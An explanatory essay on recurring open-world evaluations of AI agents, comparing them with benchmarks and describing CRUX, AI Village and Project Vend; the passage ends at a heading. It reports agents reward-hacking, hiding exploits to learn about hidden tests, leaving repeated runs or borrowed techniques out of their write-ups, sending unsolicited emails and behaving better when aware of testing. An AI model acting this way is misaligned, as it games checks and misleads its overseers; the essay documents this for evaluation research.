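# Designing and running recurring open-world evaluations of AI systems

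## What open-world evaluations are and why some groups repeat them

An open-world evaluation tests an AI agent on one or a few long real-world tasks, and evaluators judge the agent mainly by closely studying what it did. In one, an agent had to build an iPhone app and get it through Apple's review. In another, an agent ran a small office shop with real stock and customers. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) named these tests and compared them with benchmarks, the field's usual method. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually scored automatically, on which evaluators compare many systems. Several groups now run ongoing series of open-world evaluations.

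### Agents, scaffolds and logs

An agent is an AI model that takes actions over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The model decides what to do, and software called a scaffold supplies its tools, memory and instructions and keeps it running. The scaffold works in a loop, feeding the result of each action back to the model. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes loops that range from a handful of model calls to thousands of steps. Any result therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, and a poor scaffold can make a strong model look weak. Elicitation is evaluators' term for trying to get the best performance a model can give.

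A run is one attempt at a task, from start to finish. The log contains the agent's actions, outputs and recorded reasoning during that run. The reasoning deserves particular attention because, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, it often shows an agent's intent before the agent's actions do. An intervention is anything a person does during the run that helps, corrects or redirects the agent.

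Evaluators also distinguish the task from the construct, which is the ability that the evaluation claims to measure. The App Store experiment used a deliberately simple iPhone app because its construct was the ability to get software through Apple's submission process, and programming skill was secondary.

### Five dimensions and a borderline case

Kapoor and colleagues use five questions to judge whether an evaluation is open-world. They go by the overall pattern of answers, and no single answer is decisive. The table applies the questions to the App Store experiment, which is a clear case, and to Claude Plays Pokémon, which is less clear. Claude Plays Pokémon is a livestream, started in February 2025, in which Anthropic's model Claude plays the 1990s video game *Pokémon Red*.

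| Dimension | Question | App Store experiment | Claude Plays Pokémon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Does the agent work among live users, services or platforms? | Yes, with Apple's own reviewers | No, the game runs in a sandbox (a closed environment under the evaluators' control) |
| Complexity and length | Would the task take a person days or weeks, over many interdependent steps? | Yes, submission often takes several days | Roughly: about 26 hours of play for a person, weeks for the agent |
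| Number of tasks | Are there few enough tasks for close inspection? | One | One |
| Human intervention | May people step in when an obstacle has nothing to do with the ability under test? | Yes | Doubtful |
| Method of judging | Do evaluators rely mainly on reading logs, rather than on an average score? | Yes | Partly |

Kapoor and colleagues count Claude Plays Pokémon as an open-world evaluation, even though it runs in a sandbox, because it is a single long task with human intervention and qualitative judgement. The intervention is hard to find, however, since their own survey of past cases lists setup as the only human role. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, a viewer's account from March 2025, describes help given between runs. The second run ended after 35,000 actions with Claude 3.7 Sonnet stuck, and the third began with a new memory system in the scaffold.

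The method of judging is mixed too. Anthropic presented the February 2025 result as a chart of game milestones against the number of actions, which is close to a benchmark score. The stream's creator, David Hershey, told Mint that the game lets Anthropic evaluate a model quantitatively (*How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI's intelligence*, January 2026). But the chart doesn't show why progress stopped, which people who watched the stream could explain. On the second run, Claude spent 78 hours in a cave called Mt. Moon. On the third, as *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* recounts, it deleted its notes on the cave's layout because it had wrongly concluded that it was already through. The fifth dimension concerns findings of this second kind, and they are the better reason for counting the stream as an open-world evaluation.

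A long test with realistic-sounding conditions can still be a benchmark rather than an open-world evaluation. Researchers at Princeton built CEO-Bench, in which an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The agent faces delayed feedback, hidden customer preferences and shifting competition, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* (June 2026). CEO-Bench is a benchmark because the company is simulated and the score is the cash left at the end. Anthropic used agents in a real setting, to look for security flaws in the Firefox browser, but mainly to get the flaws fixed. Kapoor and colleagues would count such work as an open-world evaluation only if someone had documented the agent's role systematically and in public.

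They place open-world evaluations at the far end of a range with five levels. The first level is question-answering tests such as MMLU, which are often multiple-choice and easy to grade but unlike anything users do with a model. The second is open-ended chat tests, which capture more nuance but cover only short exchanges. The third is outcome-only agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which give an agent a realistic task, such as a real software issue, and record only whether it finished. At the fourth level, evaluators also read the logs to see how the agent succeeded or failed, but the tasks are still predefined and run in a sandbox. Open-world evaluations use neither a sandbox nor automatic grading. The same tasks can fall at different levels depending on who administers them. For example, OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of professional work tasks, for grading by human experts, but people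 commonly cite results from a version graded by a language model.

### Why a benchmark score can mislead in both directions

A benchmark task needs an exact specification and a procedure that decides whether an answer passes. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, needs the same two things, so benchmark tasks can also be used for training. Kapoor and colleagues point out that Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a platform for such training. Keeping the test tasks secret helps only partly, since the tasks that developers do train on may closely resemble them. Another problem is contamination, where the agent has already seen the task or its answer in training data or online.

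An AI system can score well on a benchmark with only modest ability. Project maintainers would reject many of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the automatic tests. Agents sometimes exploit bugs in the test itself. This is a form of reward hacking, which means meeting the measure of success without doing the intended task. A developer who optimizes for scores may also make the model worse for its users. For example, a model that always guesses will score higher on multiple-choice medical questions than one that admits doubt, but it will be less helpful to a doctor.

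Scores can also understate an agent's ability when something incidental stops it. The agent might meet a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to check that a visitor is human), hit a limit on how many requests it may send, or be unable to operate a badly made button. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks records each of these as a failure, because nobody can clear the obstacle every time. Limited budgets also make scores understate ability. Building a C compiler with Claude cost Anthropic about $20,000 in early 2026, and no one can afford several hundred tasks on that scale, so benchmark designers choose small tasks and small budgets.

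Whether an obstacle is incidental depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A CAPTCHA is incidental when testing whether an agent can do a week of office work. But if the evaluation tests whether agents could flood a website with fake accounts, getting past the CAPTCHA is part of the task, and an evaluator who solves it for the agent is no longer testing that ability.

Benchmark designers can fix some of these problems by reading logs, measuring reliability as well as accuracy, and releasing corrected versions. Kapoor and colleagues agree that these fixes are valuable, but note that a new version can take months and that a fair comparison then requires rerunning the older models. Many flaws are discovered only when a stronger model finds a shortcut that nobody foresaw.

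### Average and best-case performance

Behind the argument about budgets and obstacles lies a difference in what evaluators want to know. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. Its average performance is *p*. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which evaluators write as pass@*k*, is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

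If an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability *p* = 0.1, the chance of at least one success in *k* = 20 independent attempts is about 0.88. A company that wants to hand over its bookkeeping cares about *p*, and an agent that fails nine times in ten is useless to it. A spammer can discard the failures, so the same agent is good enough if they can afford twenty attempts.

Best-case performance is broader than pass@*k*. It covers what an agent can do with a generous budget, a good scaffold and a person on hand to clear incidental obstacles. Early warning requires measuring it because these favourable conditions may become common. Models get cheaper and scaffolds improve, so a task that once took an expert team and $20,000 may later need neither. The average result of small-budget attempts could stay near zero until the ability was already common, which is too late for the institutions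 that have to adapt. Best-case results are also less affected by evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Models increasingly have this awareness and may behave better because of it, but an agent that completes a hard task has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test.

The weakness is that a single success gives a poor estimate of *p*. An agent with *p* = 0.1 has a one in ten chance of succeeding on its only run, and if it does, a reader of the write-up cannot tell it from an agent that nearly always succeeds. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that evaluators report pass@*k*, or the success rate per dollar, when they can afford to. A single failure is even weaker evidence, because the cause may be the model, the scaffold, or a budget that ran out. A warning based on the best case may also turn out to be a false alarm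 if success stays expensive and unreliable for years.

### What benchmarks still do better

Open-world evaluations mostly cannot rank models the way benchmarks can. With one or two runs per agent, two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. Another group also cannot repeat the test exactly, because live websites change and hints and finished solutions accumulate online. Kapoor and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal, citing the statistician David Donoho, who called the culture of shared, reproducible targets the "secret sauce" of machine learning's progress over fifty years. They accept losing such targets because they think standardisation is part of what makes benchmarks unlike real work.

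An open-world evaluation may produce no score, only a description that readers have to weigh for themselves. Much of the field would consider that a serious drawback. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an evaluation as giving a system tasks, checking its answers or actions, and producing a score. Ghosh's aim is to make such scores easier to compare and scrutinise by sharing tasks and code.

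The cost advantage of benchmarks is shrinking. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (October 2026) that evaluating several of the agents on one benchmark, ExploitBench, cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits. Their group, which overlaps with the one that named open-world evaluations, recommends such evaluations alongside more rigorous benchmarks and data on how people use agents. Arvind Narayanan, a leader of the Princeton work, similarly said when Princeton University announced the project that benchmarks are useful but "can't be the entire story of AI evaluation."

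### From single demonstrations to standing programmes

Claude Plays Pokémon began as a side project. Hershey told Engadget, for *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* (April 2025), that he wanted to understand how Claude copes with working over a very long period. Two longer-lived efforts, AI Village and Project Vend, followed within months. In AI Village, several agents share a group chat and pursue goals such as raising money for charity. For Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs gave Claude an office shop to run.

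Open-world evaluations became more frequent in early 2026. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, the April 2026 essay version of a paper by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, surveyed ten cases, seven of them from January to March of that year. Besides the C compiler, the cases included a web browser that hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents wrote in a week. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave Claude Code and ChatGPT Atlas three tasks from his own job and found that formatting and invented facts held them back. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to train a neural network to behave like a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed and reward-hacked when left alone, but Claude Code succeeded with human guidance.

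The people behind these projects had mostly worked separately, and their reported costs ran from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation to difficulty. Often the only account came from the people who ran the test. An OpenAI employee reported on a 25-hour run of GPT-5.3 Codex that produced 35,000 lines of code for a design tool, but did not seriously examine whether the tool was any good. Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every case lacked at least one of four things: a clear construct, a record of interventions, public logs, or an account of cost alongside capability. They named the class partly to make these omissions visible. Their paper later appeared in the listings of ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, and they started their own programme, CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations).

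The first aim of such a programme is to warn institutions in time. New abilities spread through the economy more slowly than they appear in the laboratory, but institutions can use that delay to prepare only if they know what is coming. CRUX told Apple about the App Store experiment four weeks before publishing, because agents that can get one app approved might soon submit thousands.

A programme can also look for weaknesses that benchmarks miss. By mid-2026, agents were making progress on many benchmarks of AI research tasks with easily checked answers, and some observers inferred that AI was close to automating its own development. CRUX tried a shadow evaluation, in which agents work on the question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the answer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the graders rejected both papers written by frontier agents of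 the time. The agents had dropped their most ambitious targets within the first day and finished with more than half of their API budget unspent. A benchmark of short, checkable tasks gives agents little opportunity to fail in that way.

The third aim is to track AI progress over time. In August 2025, Anthropic had two teams of people program a robot dog, one with Claude's help and one without. It later gave Claude Opus 4.7 some of the same tasks, and the model finished every task that at least one team had completed, at least ten times faster. The Pokémon games provide a longer record. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten a later game, *Pokémon FireRed*, with a minimal scaffold that gave it only vision, whereas earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools.

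Results in such a series are hard to interpret because more than the model can change between runs. By the time Opus 4.7 won, the scaffold had gained a zoom tool and a store of screenshots that it lacked in 2025. Agents with internet access also gain an advantage each year because they can look up more. CRUX mostly avoids this problem by planning a new task for each evaluation, but this means it will have no trend line. Its record will be a dated list of what agents managed to do and where they failed.

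## Who runs the programmes and how the work is divided

CRUX is a research collaboration led from Princeton University. A charity runs AI Village. Anthropic, which makes the model under test, runs Project Vend with Andon Labs. Who runs a programme affects which models it can test, how long it lasts and how much of the evidence outsiders can see.

### CRUX

CRUX started in April 2026 with 17 members. Five, all at Princeton, form the core team: Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan, Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz and Stephan Rabanser. The other twelve came from universities such as Stanford, Johns Hopkins and Georgetown, non-profits, companies including Microsoft and Adaption Labs, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Some had already run open-world evaluations. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, for instance, had led the attempt to have agents train a neural network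 to work as a general-purpose computer. Another member, Shoshannah Tekofsky, writes about AI Village for AI Digest, the charity that runs it.

The core team did nearly all the work on the App Store experiment. According to Kapoor and colleagues, Kapoor and Narayanan designed the task, Schwartz built the agent and ran the evaluation, and Kirgis led the log analysis and the survey of earlier cases. The twelve members outside the core team mostly commented on the essay and on how to interpret the results.

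The research experiment needed more people because its two main runs lasted six days each and judging the agents' papers took specialist knowledge that the core team mostly lacked. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 authors and describes what each did.

| Job | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Conceiving the project | Kapoor and Narayanan, with Cozmin Ududec and Magda Dubois of the UK AI Security Institute |
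| Writing the research questions and advising on budgets | Authors of the two unpublished papers |
| Building the agents | Kirgis and Schwartz |
| Predicting the results in advance | Twelve collaborators, in a survey |
| Reading the logs | Kirgis and Schwartz, with seven further readers |
| Grading the agents' papers | David Africa, Konstantinos Voudouris, Viet Nguyen and Rabanser |
| Drafting the report | Kapoor and Kirgis |

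Five of the seven extra log readers had no institutional affiliation, one was at Berkeley, and one was at the UK AI Security Institute. Six of the project's 24 authors work at the institute, one more than at Princeton.

The term "outside experts" overstates the graders' separation from the project, since all four are also authors of the CRUX paper. Rabanser belongs to the core team and had co-written one of the two unpublished papers, although that paper's lead author, Nguyen, drafted the review. Africa and Voudouris helped to set up the experiment, took part in the prediction survey and then graded one of the agents' papers. Forecasters have some reason, however slight, to want their forecasts to come true. CRUX partly offset these problems by publishing the graders' reviews in full and inviting other specialists to judge the work. Such overlap is also hard to avoid, because very few people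 know an unpublished research question well enough to grade an answer to it.

Two philanthropic funders, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, supported both experiments. The Princeton AI Lab helped to fund the first, and OpenAI gave the team API credits to repeat part of the second with GPT-5.6 Sol. The funding statements don't include amounts. In a 2025 call for proposals on capability evaluations, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) expected typical grants of $0.2 million to $5 million. CRUX's grant may not have come through that call, but the range roughly indicates what funders will pay for such work. The models cost much less. The App Store experiment used about $1,000 in API calls, and each main research run had an API budget of $3,000, plus GPU time. The larger expense is probably the time of the people listed in the table.

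### AI Village

AI Digest started AI Village on 1 April 2025 with four agents, each with its own computer. Their first goal was to raise money for charity, and they raised about $2,000. For a later goal, they organised an event in a park that 23 people attended, according to AI Digest's *Village blog*. They then competed to sell merchandise from online shops.

The early results are hard to interpret because the agents had a lot of help. Until August 2025, anyone watching could write in the group chat. Adam Binksmith recalls in *How the AI Village works* (June 2026) that viewers freed stuck agents, sent them on random quests and occasionally trolled them. So the $2,000 and the party in the park show what weak agents could do with a crowd of volunteers helping them. AI Digest closed the chat to viewers once newer models could manage without their help.

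AI Digest adds each new frontier model from the leading developers, and by mid-2026 the programme had grown to more than 15 agents. They usually work in two chat rooms, one for the best model from each leading developer and one for the rest, so that older models don't distract the newest ones. The agents get a new goal most weeks. Their working day was four hours in June 2026. It had risen to eight by late July, according to AI Village's FAQ.

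According to Kapoor and colleagues' summary of the 2025 findings, the agents kept hallucinating, judged their own success poorly and got stuck in unproductive loops, but the models that arrived late in the year were clearly better. Trouble with graphical interfaces held the agents back even on basic tasks, and some tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. The programme has also produced results that a benchmark would not. When the agents ran an experiment on human participants in 2025, they lost one of the conditions. In May 2026, AI Village reported that more capable AI had raised less money, adding that "it helps if your donors are human". Fundraising totals depend on the audience as well as the fundraiser, so they are a poor guide to progress between models.

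In July 2026, Tekofsky described how the agents had trained a model to act as their leader. Kirgis and colleagues note that poor choice of data was a main cause of failure there, as it was in CRUX's research experiment, where both reviews criticised the data that the agents chose. Because the tasks were different, this close agreement is stronger evidence than a second run of the same test would be. It isn't fully independent, though, because Tekofsky also co-wrote the CRUX paper.

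AI Digest informally checked whether its scaffold was causing the agents' failures by adding a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5, running in a scaffold based on Anthropic's Claude Code. Over four months, the staff noticed no major difference between the two copies. The comparison would have missed a modest difference, but it makes it less likely that the standard scaffold was severely limiting that model's performance.

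Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of AI Village at about $50,000 a year in their survey of past evaluations. By June 2026, Binksmith was putting computing and infrastructure at around $10,000 a month. The FAQ still gave the same figure after the working day had doubled, so it is best read as an order of magnitude. The programme relies partly on donations. One supporter gave $100,000, enough for about ten months of computing and infrastructure at the June 2026 rate, and guessed in *My pitch for the AI Village* that the AI safety field should be spending $4 million a year on the programme.

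### Project Vend

In the first phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic reported in June 2025, an agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small automated store in Anthropic's office for several weeks. It managed the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. According to Kapoor and colleagues, poor planning, hallucinations and excessive discounts cost it nearly all its revenue.

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs used newer models and expanded to several locations. Anthropic reported that the shop made a profit every week. But staff at the *Wall Street Journal*, who took part as red-teamers (people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave), talked the agent into giving all its products away. These results are compatible because weekly profit measures how well the agent trades with mostly well-behaved customers, while the journalists were testing whether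 it could resist manipulation. An evaluator who looked only at the accounts would have thought the shop was doing much better than it was.

Andon Labs began a third phase in early 2026. It gave a Claude-based agent called Luna a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and told it to make a profit. Luna's job includes designing the brand, choosing the products and hiring human employees. This is a much harder test than the office store, and mistakes matter more when they affect someone's job. The test could last as long as the lease, which should run into 2029, and Anthropic will release many models before then. If Andon Labs upgrades the agent during the test, the shop's accounts will reflect the work of several models, and each finding will need the name of the model running the shop at the time.

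Kapoor and colleagues see an economic argument for the project, though neither company had disclosed what it cost at the time of their survey. Researchers first studied AI shopkeeping in simulations, but as agents improve, simulations have to become more elaborate to challenge them and to stop them from cheating. Opening a real shop may eventually be cheaper as well as more realistic.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the three arrangements

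| | CRUX | AI Village | Project Vend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from developers | High, with some API credits from OpenAI | High, with models from several developers | Low, since Anthropic helps to test its own model |
| Continuity | New task and new graders each time | Weekdays since April 2025, and agents keep their memories | Same kind of business through three phases |
| Access to models | Public releases, plus whatever developers grant | Public releases, for as long as developers keep them running | Anthropic can supply any of its own models |
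| Control over publication | The core team | AI Digest, though anyone can watch live | Anthropic and Andon Labs |

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing its agent's losses, which were not good publicity. Readers still see only what the company chose to write up and can't tell what it left out. Bringing in the *Wall Street Journal* partly fixed this, because the journalists had no reason to hide the agent's failures and could report what happened themselves.

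CRUX isn't fully independent either. OpenAI provided the credits for a run in which its model failed in much the same ways as Anthropic's, and the paper reports this plainly. The credits don't seem to have made the verdict more favourable, although the sum was small. Some of the core team are known for their views on how fast AI will progress, which could also bias the work.

AI Village has by far the best continuity, and its nearly uniform scaffold lets AI Digest watch old and new models side by side. Comparing them is still not simple, because the agents carry their memories from one goal to the next. A long-running agent may have a year of notes, accounts and half-finished projects that a new one lacks. AI Digest also loses agents when developers shut down the underlying models, since an outside programme can't keep those models running for comparison.

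Control over publication matters less if the underlying record is open. AI Digest has offered researchers more than a year of agent transcripts, partly because its own staff can examine only a fraction of them. CRUX released its logs for the App Store experiment, but for one of the two research questions it had to hold back the detailed logs and the agent's paper because the original paper was still unpublished. That secrecy was part of the design, to guard against contamination.

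### When the developer limits the model

CRUX tested whether frontier agents could do AI research, but it could not use Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5. Kirgis and colleagues explain that Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research and development. They used Claude Opus 4.8 for the main runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for the repeat. As of August 2026, they were trying to get access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5 for follow-up experiments.

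Running the limited model anyway would have helped only if it had succeeded. If Fable 5 had failed, nobody outside Anthropic could have told whether the model lacked the ability or the company had disabled it. This is a serious problem for CRUX, which is meant to measure best-case performance. CRUX can improve a poor scaffold and raise a small budget, but it can't remove a limit the developer has built in. The paper's negative result therefore applies to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026, and leaves open what an unrestricted Fable 5 would have done.

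Access to a model can also be partial because, as Chen and colleagues point out, frontier developers now release summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the raw text. This is a loss for open-world evaluators, since a summary may omit the one sentence that explains why an agent gave up on an idea or invented a phone number.

### Pre-release access, safe harbours and embedded evaluators

Kapoor and colleagues first ask developers for access to models before release, the first of two requests. An open-world evaluation can take weeks to run and analyse, so if evaluators start on release day, the public will have the model well before evaluators can warn them of any problems.

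The second is a legal safe harbour, a commitment not to act against outside evaluators whose testing would otherwise break the terms of service. Safety testing often involves trying to make a model do what those terms forbid. The proposal goes back to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, including Kapoor and Narayanan. It asked developers to protect good-faith researchers from account suspensions as well as lawsuits.

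Such a safe harbour would only partly cover open-world evaluations, because the agents work on other companies' platforms. A promise from Anthropic would not have stopped Apple from closing the account that CRUX's agent was using. CRUX dealt with this risk by following Apple's rules. People set up the developer account, and the agent had to get the team's approval before it released the app. An evaluation of spam or fraud could not follow the platform's rules, so it would also need the platform's agreement.

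Neither kind of protection was standard by late 2026. In October, Chen and colleagues still listed fear of retaliation among the obstacles independent evaluators face, along with cost and limited access to models. There has been more progress on embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company. In autumn 2026, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #188*, the leaders of major technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety that called for embedded evaluators. The accord was only "morally binding". That November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included them in the legislation outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. By early December, OpenAI had announced that it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluation, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197*.

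Embedding could solve the Fable 5 problem if the company let embedded evaluators use the unrestricted model. But they might lose some of the independence that made outsiders worth having, because the company would decide whom to admit and, unless the terms ruled it out, could influence what they published. Chen and colleagues argue that embedded evaluators will need independence, transparency and rigorous methods if the public is to trust them. A university group that wasn't invited would gain nothing and would still need a safe harbour.

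A programme could also work through a government institute, but politics can interrupt that arrangement. In the same autumn issue that covered the accord, Mowshowitz reported that the White House was cutting off the UK AI Security Institute. Two issues later, *AI #190* reported that the institute had regained access. A programme that depended on the institute for early access would have had to wait for the two governments to settle the matter, whereas CRUX had run its experiments on models available through ordinary commercial APIs.

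## How often to evaluate and which tasks to choose

In April 2026, CRUX planned to run and publish an evaluation on a new task every one to two months. It published the App Store experiment on 16 April and the research experiment about fifteen weeks later, in late July. MINT Research's newsletter of 30 July, *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), covers the rejected papers. CRUX seems not to have published a third evaluation by early December. At a rate of one every two months, it would have published four by then.

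### What sets the pace

The agent's working time is a small part of the time an evaluation takes. In the App Store experiment, the agent built and submitted its app in 45 minutes, then waited ten days for Apple to approve it. CRUX also gave Apple four weeks' notice before publishing. The two waits total 38 days, so this task could not have fitted a monthly schedule even if setup, log reading and writing had taken no time.

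The research experiment was slow for other reasons. Besides the two six-day main runs, the team made two pilot runs and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol. Kirgis and colleagues say that grading a paper properly takes an expert days. The team also spent more than a hundred hours on the logs, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

Reusing a design would shorten this process, while faster models would hardly help. The Princeton team had wanted to test open-ended research for two years before it settled on a method, which it can now reuse in its next shadow evaluation. A team with enough people can also start one run while experts are still grading the last. Or it can prepare a task and hold it until a new model comes out, though any live website it uses may change in the meantime.

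### What a slow pace costs

CRUX's main research runs used Claude Opus 4.8. By mid-November, Anthropic had released Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Abilities may have changed a good deal over the same months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

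When evaluations are infrequent, negative findings are more likely to become outdated than positive ones. A newer model is unlikely to fail at a task that an earlier one completed, but someone reading CRUX's negative finding from July in December can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra would have written a better paper.

Some failures do persist in newer models, but evaluators can only find this out by running those models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where Hong works. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although the two models in the title lead the group's index of benchmark results.

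With a fixed calendar, evaluators also have to publish dull results. If they publish only when they have something striking, readers may mistake a series of surprises for the normal rate of progress.

### Three schedules

A programme can set a new task each time, keep one setting running, or repeat the same task on each new model.

| Schedule | Example | What it can show about change | Main weakness |
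|---|---|---|---|
| New task each time | CRUX's plan of April 2026 | That agents can now do something nobody had tested | No measure of how fast agents are improving |
| One setting kept running | AI Village, Project Vend | How agents cope over months, and whether newer models do better at familiar work | The setting, the agents' memories and the people around them change too |
| Same task on each new model | The robot-dog tasks that Anthropic reused | How a new model compares with an old one | Solutions spread, and models find shortcuts |

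In April, CRUX's agent succeeded in publishing a breathing-exercise app with Claude Opus 4.6. In July, its agents failed at writing a conference paper with the newer Opus 4.8. The tasks are too different for these results to show that Claude had got worse. The advantage of a new task is that neither the agent nor its developer is likely to have practised it.

Keeping one setting running saves most of the setup work and can catch problems that take months to develop, but people in the setting adapt to the agents. OpenAI's success rates come from such a workplace, and the company warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Such a change could shift the overall success rate substantially even if the agents stayed the same. OpenAI's agents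 succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference (running a trained model). If researchers delegated equal numbers of each, the overall rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to three-quarters of the tasks, the rate would rise to about 66%. The rate could also fall if growing trust led researchers to hand over harder work.

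Repeating the same task avoids that problem and gives results that are easy to follow. The non-profit Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation. Human graders compare each agent's work with a paid professional's. When the index came out, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. By October 2026, the top models matched the professional on about a fifth of projects, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*.

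The newer models also had stronger scaffolds, so better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is more useful evidence about the models, since both had the stronger scaffolds.

### Why repeated tasks drift

An open-world task is less stable than a set of freelance projects with fixed briefs. Kapoor and colleagues even say that the same evaluation run a year later is no longer comparable.

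Suppose CRUX repeated the App Store experiment in 2027. Apple might have changed its forms or tightened its review by then, perhaps because of CRUX's warning. There is already some evidence that reviews take longer because coding agents have increased the number of submissions. CRUX has also published its logs, so an agent with a browser could find a worked example of the task, including the mistakes. Stricter review would make the task harder and the published logs would make it easier, so an evaluator couldn't tell in which direction the result was biased.

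Cutting off the internet solves part of this. The company Prime Intellect did so in August 2026, when it repeated a research task with newer models. In its earlier experiments, agents had struggled to come up with new ideas, possibly because they focused on code changes that other people had already posted. Without internet access, the agents still produced no fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked best resembled ones in the published literature. The new results were also harder to compare with the earlier ones, because both the models and the rules had changed.

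Changing the scaffold can affect scores as much as changing the model. MINT Research describes a case from one of the ARC reasoning tests in which the official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions from its context. When the scaffold kept the reasoning and condensed older material instead, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Evaluators who update their scaffold between rounds could mistake a gain of this size for a better model, but if they never update it, they will underrate new models that the old scaffold doesn't suit. The only clean solution is to run both models on both scaffolds, which doubles the number of runs.

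Models can also find new ways around a task that hasn't changed. In June 2026 the independent evaluator METR (2026) began testing GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard set of software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. The model sometimes hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test. The final measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts, so comparing it with an earlier model's score partly compares how much each model cheated.

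### When newer models already know the answer

Epoch AI ran into contamination while it was still writing up its results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the group's test of whether an agent could discover a new machine-learning technique by itself. Agents had to develop a new training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

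GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper, and neither came close to matching its results. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but this fell to 15% after Epoch AI accounted for the method's slower training and excluded improvements outside the task's scope. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Sol's write-up left this out, and Fable 5's mentioned it only in passing.

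Before Epoch AI finished its write-up, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.1. The training data for both models probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of memorising its details. Astra got the highest score in the test by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention the technique in its account of the work but had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly.

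Astra was carrying out an idea it already knew, but the scores alone would make it seem better at inventing techniques. Owen and Bye recognize this and draw the narrower conclusion that implementing ideas is still an obstacle, as well as having them, since even the models that knew the method couldn't match the original result. They also gave Fable 5, an older model, the text of the paper so that it had the same advantage as the newer ones. This makes the comparison fairer, but it only measures how well the models implement a known method.

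The SDPO paper came out in January 2026, and Astra came out in September. The question was therefore new to the models for only about eight months. Keeping the agents offline could not extend this period, because the knowledge was already in the models. Any programme that builds a task on published work should expect a similar limit.

Epoch AI plans to repeat the method. A programme can do this with a new paper each time, keeping the procedure, budget and grading the same. CRUX's shadow evaluations also allow this, since unpublished papers supply fresh questions. But some papers are harder than others, and with only two in each round, better results on an easier pair could be mistaken for progress.

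### Rerunning the old model

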